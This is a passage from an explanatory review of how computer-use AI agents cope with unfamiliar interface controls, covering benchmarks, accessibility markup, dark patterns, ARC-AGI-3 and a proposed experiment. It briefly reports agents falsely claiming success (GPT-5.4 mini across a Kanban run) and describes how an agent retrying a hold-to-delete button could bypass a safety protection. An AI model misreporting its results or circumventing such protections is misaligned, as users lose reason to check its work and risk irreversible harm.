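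A short search found no results on either suite for more recent models. Grounding scores have risen quickly, so these models would probably do better, especially where earlier ones failed by clicking in the wrong place. Better pointing alone wouldn't help when a model doesn't know the steps for operating a widget.

### Other tests of individual controls

ComponentBench follows earlier work that divides computer use into small parts. Guan and colleagues cite *WebSuite* (Li and Waldo, 2024), which classifies the actions that web agents perform, and *WARC-Bench* (Srivastava and colleagues, 2025), which tests short subtasks on archived web pages. In their view, no earlier benchmark combined a broad inventory of widgets with automatic checks of the end state and human reference runs.

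*UI-CUBE* (Cristescu, Talmacel and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests from the automation company UiPath, varies the design of each control more systematically. Its 136 simple tasks each use a working web page. The 20 date-picker tasks, for example, differ in layout, in whether the user clicks or types, and in whether some dates are unavailable. The time pickers include sliders and analogue clock faces. People who had never used the pages completed 97.9% of the simple tasks.

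The company tested its own agent alongside those of Anthropic and OpenAI. The agents received only screenshots, at three screen resolutions.

| Agent | 1024 × 768 | 1920 × 1080 | 4K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Computer Use 4.0 | 89.0% | 73.5% | 37.5% | 66.7% |
| OpenAI computer-use-preview | 91.2% | 84.6% | 35.3% | 70.3% |
| UiPath agent with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.6% | 82.4% | 39.0% | 68.6% |
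| UiPath agent with GPT-5 mini | 90.4% | 89.0% | 51.5% | 77.0% |
| UiPath agent with GPT-5 | 94.1% | 91.2% | 69.1% | 84.8% |

Claude and OpenAI's agent lost more than 50 points between the lowest and highest resolutions, although the controls worked the same way, so they could operate many of the controls that they failed to operate on a 4K screen. UiPath's agent with GPT-5 lost only 25 points. According to UiPath, this agent crops the screenshot around a first guess and then looks again, which probably helps with small targets. UiPath has an interest in its own agent doing well, but the tests check the final state of each page automatically, which leaves little room for favouritism in the scoring.

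At the lowest resolution, the best agent completed 128 of the 136 tasks, which is mildly encouraging evidence that agents can handle many versions of a control, including some that few websites use. However, Cristescu and colleagues don't give scores for each type of control, so all eight failures could have been on the more unusual designs. The versions they tested are also variations on known patterns. For example, an analogue clock face may be rare in a booking form, but most models' training data will have included plenty of clocks.

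The same researchers tested longer tasks in imitations of business software such as Salesforce and SAP. Agents often chose the wrong icon when icons had no text labels, particularly in less popular applications. This fits the idea that agents rely on learned meanings, but the researchers don't count these errors. Agents also clicked the right day number in the wrong month of a calendar, which is a conventional widget.

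### Controls that change while the model is computing

An agent can recognise a control, know how to use it and choose the right place to click, but still fail because the screen changes before it clicks. Even the fastest agent in ComponentBench took 3.7 times as long as a person on the tasks it completed, so a menu that stays open long enough for a person may close before an agent acts.

Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, distinguish four ways in which this can happen.

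| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Missed | A message appears and disappears before the agent receives a screenshot of it |
| Stale | A new screenshot shows that a button has moved, but the agent uses the old one |
| Invalidated | The position is right when the agent settles on its click, but the button moves before the click arrives |
| Late | The click arrives after the notification has disappeared |

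In one of their tests, the agent had to click a moving balloon. One version clicked where the balloon was when the model started working. The other kept the model's decision to click the balloon but updated the position from the latest screenshot just before clicking. The model took equally long in both versions. At 4 pixels per second and above, the first version always missed and the second always succeeded, with 100 trials at each speed.

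Another experiment tested whether changing screens confuse the agent. In the "replay" condition, the agent received the same sequence of changing screenshots as in a live test, but its response remained valid until it acted. One agent succeeded 96% of the time in this condition and 29% of the time live, so its main problem was that its responses expired before it acted.

Chen and Wang designed these tasks to make timing matter, so the results don't show how often such failures happen in everyday software. They do show how a timing failure could be mistaken for not knowing how a widget works. If an agent clicks a menu item just after the menu has closed, the next screenshot may show no effect, as it would if the item required a different action. Pausing the page while the model computes would distinguish the two cases, because it would help an agent that was too slow but not one that didn't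 know how the widget works.

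## Does access to the page's structure remove the dependence on appearance?

An agent that receives the accessibility tree doesn't have to recognise a slider by its track and handle, because the tree contains the word "slider". Most of the models in ComponentBench did better with the tree than with pixels alone. But the browser builds the tree from the page's code, and developers of unusual widgets often write their own code instead of using the browser's standard controls. The tree can therefore omit or misdescribe the controls that are hardest to interpret by sight.

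### Where the role, name and state come from

W3C's *Accessible Name and Description Computation 1.2* (2026), a draft web standard, describes how a browser builds a parallel structure of accessible objects from a page's elements. Each object can have a role (such as "slider"), a name (such as "Threshold"), and states or properties (such as "disabled" or a value of 40).

An element's role usually follows from its type. W3C's *HTML Accessibility API Mappings 1.0* (2022) maps HTML elements to roles. Developers can also assign a role with ARIA, a set of attributes that describe web controls to assistive software. The browser reports the state of a standard control, such as whether a checkbox is ticked, but the developer's script has to report every change to a custom control.

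The name can come from several places. The browser generally uses the first of these that contains any text:

1. other elements on the page that the author has designated as the label
2. a label that the author wrote in an ARIA attribute
3. an ordinary HTML label, or the alternative text of an image
4. the text inside the element, for roles such as "button" that allow it
5. the tooltip

None of these steps depends on what the control looks like. Under the rules, being fully transparent, off the screen or behind another object also doesn't by itself make an element hidden, so the tree can list a button that a pop-up covers. This may partly explain why agents that select listed elements lost more performance under visual noise than agents that choose coordinates.

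### A slider, a styled box and a drawing

Suppose three developers each build a control that sets a threshold from 0 to 100.

```html
<!-- Native slider -->
<label for="t">Threshold</label>
<input id="t" type="range" min="0" max="100" value="40">

<!-- Generic element, styled to look like a dial -->
<div class="dial"></div>

<!-- Dial drawn on a canvas -->
<canvas width="300" height="300"></canvas>
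```

The browser automatically adds the native slider to the tree as a slider called "Threshold" with a value of 40, and it updates that value when the user moves the handle.

In the second version, a style sheet draws the dial and a script makes it turn. But a `div` is a generic container, so the browser gives it no control role, name or value, and an agent's copy of the tree may leave it out altogether. The developer has to add the missing information:

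```html
<div class="dial" role="slider" tabindex="0" aria-label="Threshold"
     aria-valuemin="0" aria-valuemax="100" aria-valuenow="40"></div>
```

The script must also update the last number whenever the dial turns. If the developer forgets this, the tree will still show 40 after the user sets the dial to 70.

A descriptive tag name doesn't help. HTML lets developers define their own elements, but Dodson points out that a custom element is semantically just a `span`, a generic container. WHATWG's HTML Standard gives the example of an element named `taco-button`. The name doesn't make browsers or accessibility software treat it as a button, so its author has to add the role, label, disabled state and keyboard behaviour. Authors can get the role wrong, and the standard gives the example of a custom checkbox with the role "button". An agent that relied on the tree would then misidentify a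 control that is clear on the screen.

The canvas version is the least informative. MDN's *&lt;canvas&gt;* calls a canvas "just a bitmap" with no information about the objects drawn on it. The developer can put ordinary controls between the canvas's opening and closing tags, and TPGi's *HTML5 canvas sub DOM* confirms that browsers expose these to assistive software even though they don't appear on the screen. But the developer then has to keep the invisible controls consistent with the drawing, as HeydonWorks' *The canvas element* notes. An earlier version of HTML included a feature that linked areas of the drawing to these controls, but browsers never shipped it, according to a participant in WHATWG's *Clarify how canvas fallback content relates to the accessibility tree*. Without such a link, the tree might list the right slider but not where its dial is on the screen.

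A widget can thus be conventional on the screen and odd in the tree, or the other way round.

| Control | On the screen | In the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Native checkbox redrawn as a light bulb | Unfamiliar | An ordinary checkbox |
| Button built from a `div` | Familiar | Possibly missing |
| Native delete button that the user must hold down | Familiar | An ordinary button |
| Hand-drawn dial on a canvas | Unfamiliar | Missing, unless the author adds it |

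The tree completely solves the problem of the light bulb, but it doesn't help with the delete button, because the role "button" suggests a click as strongly as the picture does. The page's developer would have to add an accessible description such as "hold for two seconds".

The dial is unconventional in both its appearance and its place in the page's structure. Even a careful developer would have trouble describing it, because ARIA's roles are a list of familiar widget types. The closest role is "slider", which conveys that the dial has a value but not that the user sets it by dragging around the rim. If the developer also makes the arrow keys change the value, as is usual for sliders, the agent can use those instead of dragging.

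Desktop software has similar interfaces for assistive tools, and some of these interfaces also list the actions an element supports. *Tactile* (2026) describes an agent system built on this information and argues that it is good enough for an agent to consult first but too incomplete to be its only source.

### The same components from nine sources

While developing Affora, a design system for interfaces that both people and agents use, Gao tested how much the underlying code matters. In the first of three studies, Gao built 60 components in plain HTML and again with each of eight popular component libraries, keeping the content and goals of the tasks the same. The agent succeeded 91% of the time with plain HTML and between 68.3% and 86.7% of the time with the libraries.

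The agent operated a hierarchical list in all three attempts with plain HTML, Bootstrap and shadcn, but in none with Tailwind, Ant Design, React Aria or MUI. Gao shows nine of the 60 components in detail, each with three attempts. If the other components also had three attempts each, every overall percentage is based on 180 attempts. That is enough to establish the gap between 91% and 68.3%, but the gap between 91% and 86.7% could be due to chance.

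Gao traces the failures to three recurring problems. Some options appeared in the page's structure only after the agent had opened a menu, some controls had a role or state that was hard to determine, and some actions gave little sign of their result. In a separate sequence of repairs, correcting the roles and other semantics raised success from 43% to 67%, and making the available choices and current state explicit raised it to 90%. Correcting the semantics therefore accounted for only about half the improvement, because an agent can know that a control is a dropdown without knowing its options.

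Sliders remained difficult even with access to the page's structure, as in ComponentBench. Across all nine implementations, the agent set a slider correctly in only 3 of 27 attempts. This includes 1 of 3 attempts with the native slider, even though its entry in the tree is as clear as possible.

This evidence is preliminary. Gao is an independent researcher who worked alone and also wrote the test harness, which runs the agents and records their results. The agents used small and mid-tier models, Luna and Terra from the GPT-5.6 series, at a low reasoning setting. A stronger model might compensate for poor markup by exploring more. All the components were standard types, so the study shows how missing information about familiar widgets hurts performance, but not how agents handle new kinds of widgets.

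### Unusual looks with the structure intact

Gao's second study showed five components in 16 visual themes and six layouts, while keeping the structure and the tasks the same. An agent that read the page's structure completed 99.5% of tasks, the same as with the browser's default look. An agent that worked from pixels completed 92% in the themes and 94% with the default look.

A second part of the study came closer to testing unconventional design. Gao varied one visual property at a time over five steps, from contradicting convention to reinforcing it. The success rate stayed between 98.7% and 99.8% and didn't rise steadily as the cues became more conventional.

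The agent in that test received marked targets, so the result is weaker evidence than it looks that agents don't need familiar visual cues. If a button looks exactly like a line of ordinary text, a person or a pixel-only agent might not recognise it as clickable. With set-of-marks, the number on the button shows that it is a control, and the button's wording will often be enough for the agent to choose it.

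The scores were also so close to 100% that conventional cues could hardly have improved them. Such cues might matter on harder tasks, or for an agent that had to find the controls itself. Gao therefore warns against applying the result to agents that work from raw pixels. The study supports the narrower claim that an agent given the controls' locations can complete simple tasks even when the controls look misleading.

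The third study compared seven familiar design principles and likewise found that the value of visual signifiers depended on the input the agent received. It also tested ordinary interface decisions. Splitting a form into several steps, for example, made the agent do more work with no demonstrated gain in completion.

### A hidden radio button

The best example of a single pattern causing an agent to fail comes from WebShop, a simulated online shop for testing agents. Gao applied Affora's published rules to it, and the agent completed 9 of 117 attempts (8%) both before and after the change.

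The cause was the way the shop hid its radio buttons. Web designers often hide the browser's round buttons and let the shopper click styled labels instead, so that a choice of size or colour looks like a row of boxes. Some ways of hiding a button, such as making it transparent, leave it in the accessibility tree, while others remove it. The shopper sees the same boxes either way, but an agent that works from a list of controls may find no radio button to select.

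When Gao extended the rules to cover this pattern, success rose to 80 of 117 attempts (68%). The improvement shows how much can depend on a single rule. Because Gao wrote that rule after seeing the failure, we can't conclude that the rules would cover the next unusual pattern. The boxes may well have been easier to understand from a screenshot than from the structure, although the structure is usually easier.

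Elsewhere, Affora's rules helped mainly where an interface had the particular defect they address. In one administrative application, Gao separated items inside menus whose labels didn't suggest their contents from items that were already visible. With the rules, success rose from 16 of 71 attempts to 46 of 72 on the first group and went from 82 of 88 to 81 of 90 on the second. Two other applications showed almost no change overall. In WebArena's shop, another standard test site, removing a useful piece of structure lowered success from 33 to 16 of 216 attempts, and restoring it raised success to 34. The agent failed most of those tasks in every condition, so structure was not its main difficulty there.

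### Markup, written instructions or callable tools

If the information is missing, a site's owner can supply it by adding ARIA attributes to the existing controls, writing a separate file of instructions for agents, or providing tools, which are functions that an agent calls directly. With a tool for setting a date, an agent sends "31 December 2025" instead of operating the calendar. Gao compared these methods with Affora, which changes the structure of the interface itself.

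| Remedy | Main set of tasks | Harder set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46 of 60 | 28 of 33 |
| ARIA and structured data | 45 of 60 | 29 of 33 |
| Instruction file | 60 of 60 | 32 of 33 |
| Affora | 60 of 60 | 33 of 33 |

Callable tools succeeded in 55 of 55 attempts, but on a different set of tasks, so the result isn't directly comparable.

The instruction file did as well as the redesign on the main set without changing the controls, so the agent could evidently carry out the actions once it had the right information. Extra ARIA made no real difference. Correcting the semantics gained 24 points in the repair sequence, but that test used different interfaces. Additional markup can't help much if the existing roles are already right and the agent is missing something else. Gao wrote these test sites, and perfect scores on them are little evidence of which remedy would be best on harder ones.

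In *CI4A*, Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026) built callable tools into 23 types of Ant Design component and used those components to rebuild pages from WebArena. Their agent completed 86.3% of 182 tasks, compared with 70.3% for the best existing agent they tested. For a cascader, a nested menu in which the user might choose a province, then a city, then a district, success rose from 74% to 100%, and the average number of steps fell from 4.2 to 1.1. The tool gave the agent every option at once, so it didn't have to open the menus one by one. If the agent sends an invalid value, the component returns an error instead of doing nothing.

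However, Qiu and colleagues compared different agents and don't report running their own without the tools, so some of the 16-point difference may come from their agent's design. When both agents worked only from text, the difference was about 6 points (75.3% vs. 69.2%). Qiu and colleagues also acknowledge that adapting each library by hand is laborious. A custom dial isn't in any library, so someone would have to write a tool just for it.

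Companies have begun to advise web developers on this. Kulikowski and More, in *Build agent-friendly websites*, published on Google's web.dev site, recommend native elements wherever possible, and an explicit role for any `div` that acts as a button. They also describe WebMCP, a proposed standard for callable tools, which Chrome has made available for trials. Chrome for Developers' *A developer toolkit to make your website agent-ready* describes new automatic checks of a site's suitability for agents, including its accessibility.

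OpenAI's *Publishers and developers FAQ* advised sites to add descriptive roles and labels so that the agent in its now-retired Atlas browser could understand them better. In *OpenAI, ARIA, and SEO*, Roselli (2025) argued that such advice would make the web worse. Screen readers use the same attributes, so labels written to attract or steer agents could make a page harder to use for the people the attributes were meant to serve.

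### An independent test of redesigned interfaces

Better design can also help agents that look at the screen. In *Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built several versions of a word processor with the same 63 functions. The original versions followed Jakob Nielsen's ten usability principles, and the revised ones added one or more of four design rules meant to help agents. The table gives success rates before and after each change.

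| Change | Qwen3-VL-8B | OpenCUA-7B | Agent-S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger buttons and permanently visible labels and states | 13% → 31% | 12% → 32% | 26% → 49% |
| Stable layout and consistent controls | 26% → 38% | 13% → 23% | 18% → 45% |
| Explicit controls for moving forward and back | 10% → 30% | 15% → 35% | 20% → 40% |
| Accessible documentation and ready-made procedures | 3% → 38% | 8% → 23% | 18% → 41% |
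| All four | 13% → 59% | 12% → 54% | 21% → 61% |

These effects are much larger than those of restyling, probably because the changes added information and simplified the actions. For example, one interface originally explained its buttons only when the pointer hovered over them, while the revised version always showed the explanations. With clearer visual states, the share of Agent-S3's runs that failed because of a grounding error fell from 42% to 12%. The share that failed because of a reasoning error rose from 25% to 37%, perhaps because more runs got far enough to fail later.

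The second row includes the change most relevant to unconventional widgets. In the original interface, the user rotated an image by dragging it, as if turning a photograph on a table. The revised version had explicit rotation controls. Liu and colleagues suggest that agents may not have learned physical metaphors like this drag gesture, but the change also removed the need for an accurate drag, so the experiment can't show whether the agents had failed to understand the gesture or to perform it.

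Liu and colleagues designed the tasks to depend on the parts of the interface they changed, so the gains would be smaller in everyday use. Four volunteers with backgrounds in computer science and AI compared screenshots of the old and new versions and mostly rated them equal. They didn't carry out the tasks, so their ratings are weak evidence that the new versions are as easy for people to use as the old ones.

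## What happens when an agent guesses a control's function wrongly?

When an agent misjudges what a control does, its action usually has no effect or the wrong one. To recover, the agent has to do four things.

1. It has to notice that the new screenshot doesn't show the expected result.
2. It has to revise its belief about what the control does.
3. It has to choose an action that fits the new belief.
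4. It has to check that this action worked before it moves on or reports success.

An agent that does all of this well may need only a few extra actions to operate an unconventional widget, while one that does it badly can fail the whole task because of a single wrong guess.

### What a failed click reveals

The grey disc with a small notch shows how much an agent can learn from one failure. The agent has to set a threshold to 70. Before it acts, the probability model assigns an 88% chance that the disc is a radio button, 9% that it is a dial and 3% that it is a status light. The agent clicks the disc, and nothing changes.

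For simplicity, we assume that a click never changes a dial or a status light, and we keep the 0.05 chance that a radio button was already on.

| | Radio button | Status light | Dial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product before the click | 0.00900 | 0.00035 | 0.00090 |
| Probability of no change | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| Product after the click | 0.00045 | 0.00035 | 0.00090 |
| Resulting probability | 26% | 21% | 53% |

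The dial is now the best guess, so the agent should try dragging. An agent that ignores the unchanged screen still puts the probability of a radio button at 88% and clicks again. On these assumptions, the second click gives it no new information, because a radio button that didn't respond to the first click was already on and won't respond to another, and neither will a dial or a light.

In practice, a better reason to click twice is that the first click may not have registered. If one click in ten is lost, a radio button is still the more likely guess after one failure, at 51% against 35% for a dial, so another click is reasonable. After two failures, a dial is more likely, at 50% against 30%, and the agent should try something else.

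The agent can also draw the wrong conclusion from its next attempt. The disc might turn only when the user drags along its rim, while the agent drags straight up. Suppose the agent has a 30% chance of choosing a drag that doesn't work on a dial. Starting from the table's last row, one failed drag would lower the probability that the disc is a dial to 25% and make a radio button the most likely option again at 42%, even though the agent was right about the dial and only dragged it the wrong way.

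### Repeated actions and false success

Agents often fail to notice that they guessed wrongly. Anthropic's current developer documentation, *Computer use tool*, warns that Claude sometimes acts as if its actions had succeeded without checking the results. This mistake is easy to make because the developer's program can return just "OK" after a click, which confirms that it sent the click but not that the control responded. The agent needs a screenshot to see whether it did.

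Claude can also send several actions together, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot. The program should stop the sequence if an action produces an error, but clicking a control that ignores clicks doesn't produce one. If Claude clicks the disc and types "70" in one batch, the typing still goes ahead, and the number may go into whatever field was already active. The final screenshot then shows a 70, and a careless agent could conclude that it has set the threshold.

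An agent may also see that nothing changed and still keep its original guess about what the control does. It might move the pointer a few pixels and click again, which helps if the first click missed the button but not if the button must be held down. Qin and colleagues saw agents get stuck this way. In ComponentBench, 55.8% of failed runs ended in a loop, although the loop usually began with some other mistake.

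An agent that correctly understands how a control works still needs an action that can operate it. UI-TARS had no way to hold down a mouse button on a desktop, but Claude's current tools include separate actions for pressing the button, moving the pointer, waiting and releasing. Claude can therefore hold down a "Delete account" button for two seconds, or follow the rim of a dial in a series of short movements. The remaining difficulty for an agent with these actions is recognizing that a control needs them.

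At the last step, the agent can report success when it has failed. GPT-5.4 mini did this throughout its Kanban run in ComponentBench. Falsely reporting success is worse than admitting failure because the user has no reason to check the work.

### When trying a control is unsafe

Trial and error is a good way for an agent to learn what a dial does if it can turn the dial back, but it may not be able to undo its first attempt with a control that sends, deletes or pays for something. The agent therefore has to consider everything an unfamiliar control might plausibly do, not just its most likely function.

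Suppose an unlabelled arrow probably exports a report but might email it to every client. Asking the user takes two minutes, and dealing with a mistaken email takes an hour. Pressing the arrow without asking saves time on average only if the chance of sending the email is below about 3%, so an agent that is 95% sure the arrow exports the report should still ask.

An unchanged screen is weaker evidence that a click failed when the control makes a payment or sends a message. A payment may go through while a slow page still shows the form, and a second click could then pay twice. Before clicking again, the agent can check the order history or sent messages.

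Some controls behave unusually for safety. A designer may require users to hold down "Delete account" to prevent accidental deletions. If an agent clicks the button by mistake, sees no effect and then tries holding it down, it bypasses the protection that should have stopped it. Trying other ways to operate an unresponsive control is useful only if the agent is sure that the user wants the result.

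An agent usually has safer ways to learn what a control does, such as hovering over it, reading its accessible description, zooming in on small text or working on a copy of the document. Anthropic advises developers who want a person to confirm consequential actions to check before every action in a batch, because one batch can complete a whole multistep operation. This works only if the program can identify which actions are consequential. If it asks for confirmation when the agent describes its next step as a payment, it won't catch an agent that has mistaken the Pay button for something else.

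### Deceptive designs

Some interfaces are deliberately deceptive. *SusBench* (2025), a test of computer-use agents, describes dark patterns as manipulative designs that mislead users into choices against their own interests and intentions. Advertisements disguised as ordinary content are one example.

*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested individual dark patterns on 700 web tasks, 600 generated and 100 from real websites. It measured both whether the agent followed its instructions and whether the dark pattern worked. Dark patterns steered agents to bad outcomes, such as privacy leaks, unwanted notifications and unexpected spending, in over 70% of tasks, compared with an average of 31% for people.

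The gap is large, but it doesn't mean that agents misread 70% of the controls, because many dark patterns use conventional widgets. If a travel site has already ticked a box that adds insurance, an agent may understand the checkbox but leave it ticked. The agents also date from 2025, and newer ones may be more careful.

*Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) found that adding more dark patterns to a page made agents more likely to fall for at least one and less likely to finish the task. Some of the first effect is expected because each added pattern gives an agent another chance to fall for one. An agent with an independent 20% chance of falling for each pattern would fall for at least one of three about 49% of the time. But agents also fell for patterns they had previously resisted, which the additional chances don't explain.

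The same researchers changed visual attributes of the patterns and tried each variation three times per agent. Three of the six agents always failed the task and never fell for the pattern. The other three became worse at the task and less susceptible to the pattern. The researchers suggest that obstructive patterns may work better when the agent can easily recognise and understand them. If so, a low rate of deception isn't always a good sign, because an agent can avoid being deceived by failing to understand the control.

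### Learning unexplained controls in ARC-AGI-3

In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds tests of general intelligence, describes a set of games that test whether a player can learn controls by trying them. The games come with no instructions or stated goal, so the player has to find out what its inputs do and what completes a level. It sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can use up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell.

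The first level is easy and teaches the basic interaction, which later levels build on. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) notes, for example, that later levels of the game FT09 have controls that change several tiles at once. A player who concluded that each control changes one tile must then revise that rule.

The scoring rewards players who learn quickly. For each completed level, the score is roughly

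(actions a typical successful person needed / actions the agent needed)²

so an agent that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%. The test stops an agent at five times the human count, where it would get only 4%. An incomplete level scores zero, and later levels carry more weight. A low score can therefore mean that an agent learned slowly, or that it never learned at all.

When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. The Decoder, a news site, reports that Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with the Standard harness. A harness is the software that passes observations to the model and controls what it can remember. With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra scored 99.9%, which leaves newer models almost no room to improve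 on the test.

### How much memory matters

The two harnesses differ mainly in memory. On the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. Provider Adapter preserves the model's earlier reasoning and compacts long conversations so the model can reuse previous work. The table shows Astra's scores at three settings for how much it reasons.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
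|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More reasoning helped Astra a lot when it had only its notes, but made almost no difference when it could build on its earlier reasoning. This suggests that on the Standard harness, Astra spent much of its effort working out the same things again.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the problem in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans or insights behind them. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

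Sol's 38.3% isn't comparable with Opus 5's 30.2%, because the public games are easier than those on the official leaderboard. OpenAI also has an obvious interest in settings that suit its models. But in comments quoted by The Decoder, François Chollet, who helped design the test, accepted general-purpose settings like these as fair, as long as they weren't developed for ARC-AGI-3 and are available to all of an API's users.

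Memory can't have been the whole problem with earlier models. Researchers built a harness after studying a few of the public games. In a variant of one game, it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, but in another the model scored 0% with or without it. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that the model could perceive and play the games well enough when given the right strategy, but couldn't find such strategies for itself.

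Astra seems much better at this. ARC Prize reports that Astra represented game mechanics as logical rules, invented a shorthand for tracking the game state, and used fewer actions than the median person tested on 96% of levels.

When the foundation says that people can solve all the games, it means only that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public set.

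### How the games differ from ordinary software

Astra's results are good evidence that a model can learn controls without explanation. Their implications for computer use are less clear, because the games leave out much of what makes ordinary software easy or difficult.

| | ARC-AGI-3 | Ordinary software |
|---|---|---|
| What the model receives | A text version of the grid | A screenshot, the accessibility tree or both |
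| Words and familiar symbols | None, by design | Labels and icons nearly everywhere |
| Goal | The player must discover it | The user usually states it |
| Possible actions | A short list, with no drags | Clicks, drags, holds and typing |
| Timing | Nothing changes between turns | Pages load, and messages appear and disappear |
| Cost of a wrong guess | A lost turn or a lost game | Sometimes a sent message or a deleted file |

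An agent that has to turn the hand-drawn dial knows its goal and can read the numbers around the rim, so in those respects its job is easier than playing ARC-AGI-3. But it also has to find the dial in an image, land the pointer on the rim and move it along a curve, none of which the games test. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, ARC Prize's organisers have stressed that closed, deterministic puzzles don't capture the open-ended complexity of the real world.

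The agent's expectations also differ. Nearly everything in the games is strange, so the player can see from the start that it must explore. A delete button that needs a long press gives no such warning. Even an agent that is excellent at exploring might not start, because it believes it already knows how the button works. The ARC-AGI-3 results are therefore better evidence about controls like the dial than about familiar-looking controls with unusual behaviour.

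### How people cope without familiar cues

People also depend on visual conventions. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) altered a video game to hide different kinds of visual information players normally use, and compared how quickly people solved each version. Hiding some of it slowed players drastically, in one case from 2 minutes to over 20.

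The general cues were critical. Players relied on being able to pick out objects and on things that look alike behaving alike. A designer who gives five buttons the same shape but makes one work differently breaks the second expectation, even if every button is labelled.

The experiment measured how long people took to solve a game, not whether they could operate a dial or a date picker, so the tenfold slowdown doesn't carry over to software. It does help in interpreting an agent's failures. If an agent takes much longer with an unconventional widget, the delay may be a reasonable result of missing information. To show a weakness peculiar to agents, one would have to find that the same widget hurts their performance much more than it hurts people's.

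ARC-AGI-3 compares people and models on the same unfamiliar controls, but a player's beliefs can't be read from a log of moves. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) adds a dataset of people thinking aloud as they play. Their comments could show whether people revise a wrong belief after fewer failures than agents do.

### Keyboard alternatives, hints and records of past attempts

When a control is awkward to operate with a mouse, using the keyboard may avoid the problem. Anthropic says that dropdowns and scrollbars can be tricky for Claude and suggests prompting it to use keyboard shortcuts. On a typical slider that moves one unit per key press, an agent can go from 40 to 70 without an accurate drag by pressing an arrow key 30 times, and Claude can send all 30 presses as one action.

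An agent can also use the keyboard to find out what a control is. If it selects the grey disc and presses an arrow key, and the number beside the disc changes, the disc is almost certainly some kind of dial. But a dial drawn on a canvas responds to arrow keys only if the developer programmed it to, and if the disc can't be selected, the key presses may change something else.

A written hint is more reliable because it supplies the missing rule directly. When a task has known difficulties, Anthropic recommends putting explicit tips in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. For recurring interactions, it suggests including screenshots and actions from a successful attempt. OpenAI's concert-hall search and Gao's test of an instruction file are also evidence that hints help. Hints are especially useful for a control that sends or deletes something, because the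 agent receives them before its first mistake. But as with recorded demonstrations, someone has to foresee the difficulty.

Developers can also make the agent check its work. Anthropic suggests prompting Claude to take a screenshot after each step, state in one sentence what it shows and whether the step succeeded, and try again if it didn't. This addresses cases where the agent wrongly assumes a step succeeded, but it could encourage repetition because the prompt doesn't specify trying something different. A developer might add an instruction to choose another kind of action after two failures.

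To choose a different action, the agent needs a record of what it has already tried. Retrodict, an agent built for ARC-AGI-3 and listed on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, logs every frame of a game and checks each proposed rule against that history before making another move. If it applied this method to the disc and the click had registered, it would immediately reject the rule "this is a radio button that is currently off", because that rule doesn't explain why the screen stayed the same.

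Karten's *Continual Harness* gives each entry in the agent's memory a confidence level from 1, an untested guess, to 5, a repeatedly confirmed rule. The levels help the agent keep speculative ideas without letting them dominate later decisions. An agent using this scheme could record "the disc turns when dragged along its rim" as a guess, raise its confidence if dragging changes the number, and try that action first the next time it needs the disc.

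## What test would show that agents depend on conventional design?

An experiment can show that agents depend on conventional design by making a control unfamiliar and keeping the rest of the task the same. The familiar and unfamiliar versions must match in size, required precision, page clutter, number of steps and written instructions. If agents fail more often on the unfamiliar version, unfamiliarity is the likely cause.

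No study covered so far does all of this:

- Wang and colleagues restyled web pages, but the controls kept their labels and were still recognisable.
- Ullrich and colleagues varied the themes, fonts and content of six apps, but every control remained a standard type.
- Guan and colleagues tested 97 types of widget that differ in precision and number of steps as well as familiarity, and they left out bespoke widgets.
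- Gao varied looks from contradicting convention to reinforcing it, but the agent received marked targets and almost always succeeded.
- Dubey and colleagues did remove familiar cues, but they tested people playing a video game.

*A Decade in a Day* (2026), a study of interfaces built for agents, keeps the task, the agent and the checking program the same and varies only the interface. The same approach would show whether agents depend on conventional design.

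### One function, two looks and two behaviours

Suppose a page has a threshold that is currently set to 40, and the instruction is "Set the threshold to 70 and press Apply."

It is better to start with one control and change its look and behaviour separately than to compare an ordinary slider with a strange knob, because turning a knob is a different movement from dragging a handle. *FineState-Bench* (2026), a test of setting controls to exact values, lists the slider, the knob and the stepper (a pair of plus and minus buttons) as separate controls for adjusting a number.

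1. The researchers build an ordinary slider with a horizontal track and a round handle 24 pixels wide. Every four pixels of dragging changes the number by one, and the current number appears beside the control.
2. They redraw it. The unfamiliar look replaces the track with a cluster of pale leaves and the handle with one dark leaf, which has the same size, position and contrast.
3. They change how it works. With the unfamiliar behaviour, dragging sideways does nothing, and the user has to drag down. Going from 40 to 70 takes a drag of 120 pixels in either case.
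4. They combine the two looks with the two behaviours to get four versions.

| | Familiar behaviour | Unfamiliar behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar look | An ordinary slider | A slider that the user drags down |
| Unfamiliar look | Leaves that the user drags sideways | Leaves that the user drags down |

This is a factorial experiment, which means it tests every combination of the two changes. The researchers can measure the effect of each change on its own and see whether one makes the other's effect worse.

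Everything else on the page stays the same, including the word "Threshold" above the control and the Apply button below it. The instruction doesn't mention dragging, because that would reveal part of the answer. Any saved value from 68 to 72 counts as correct, so an agent can miss by about eight pixels and still succeed.

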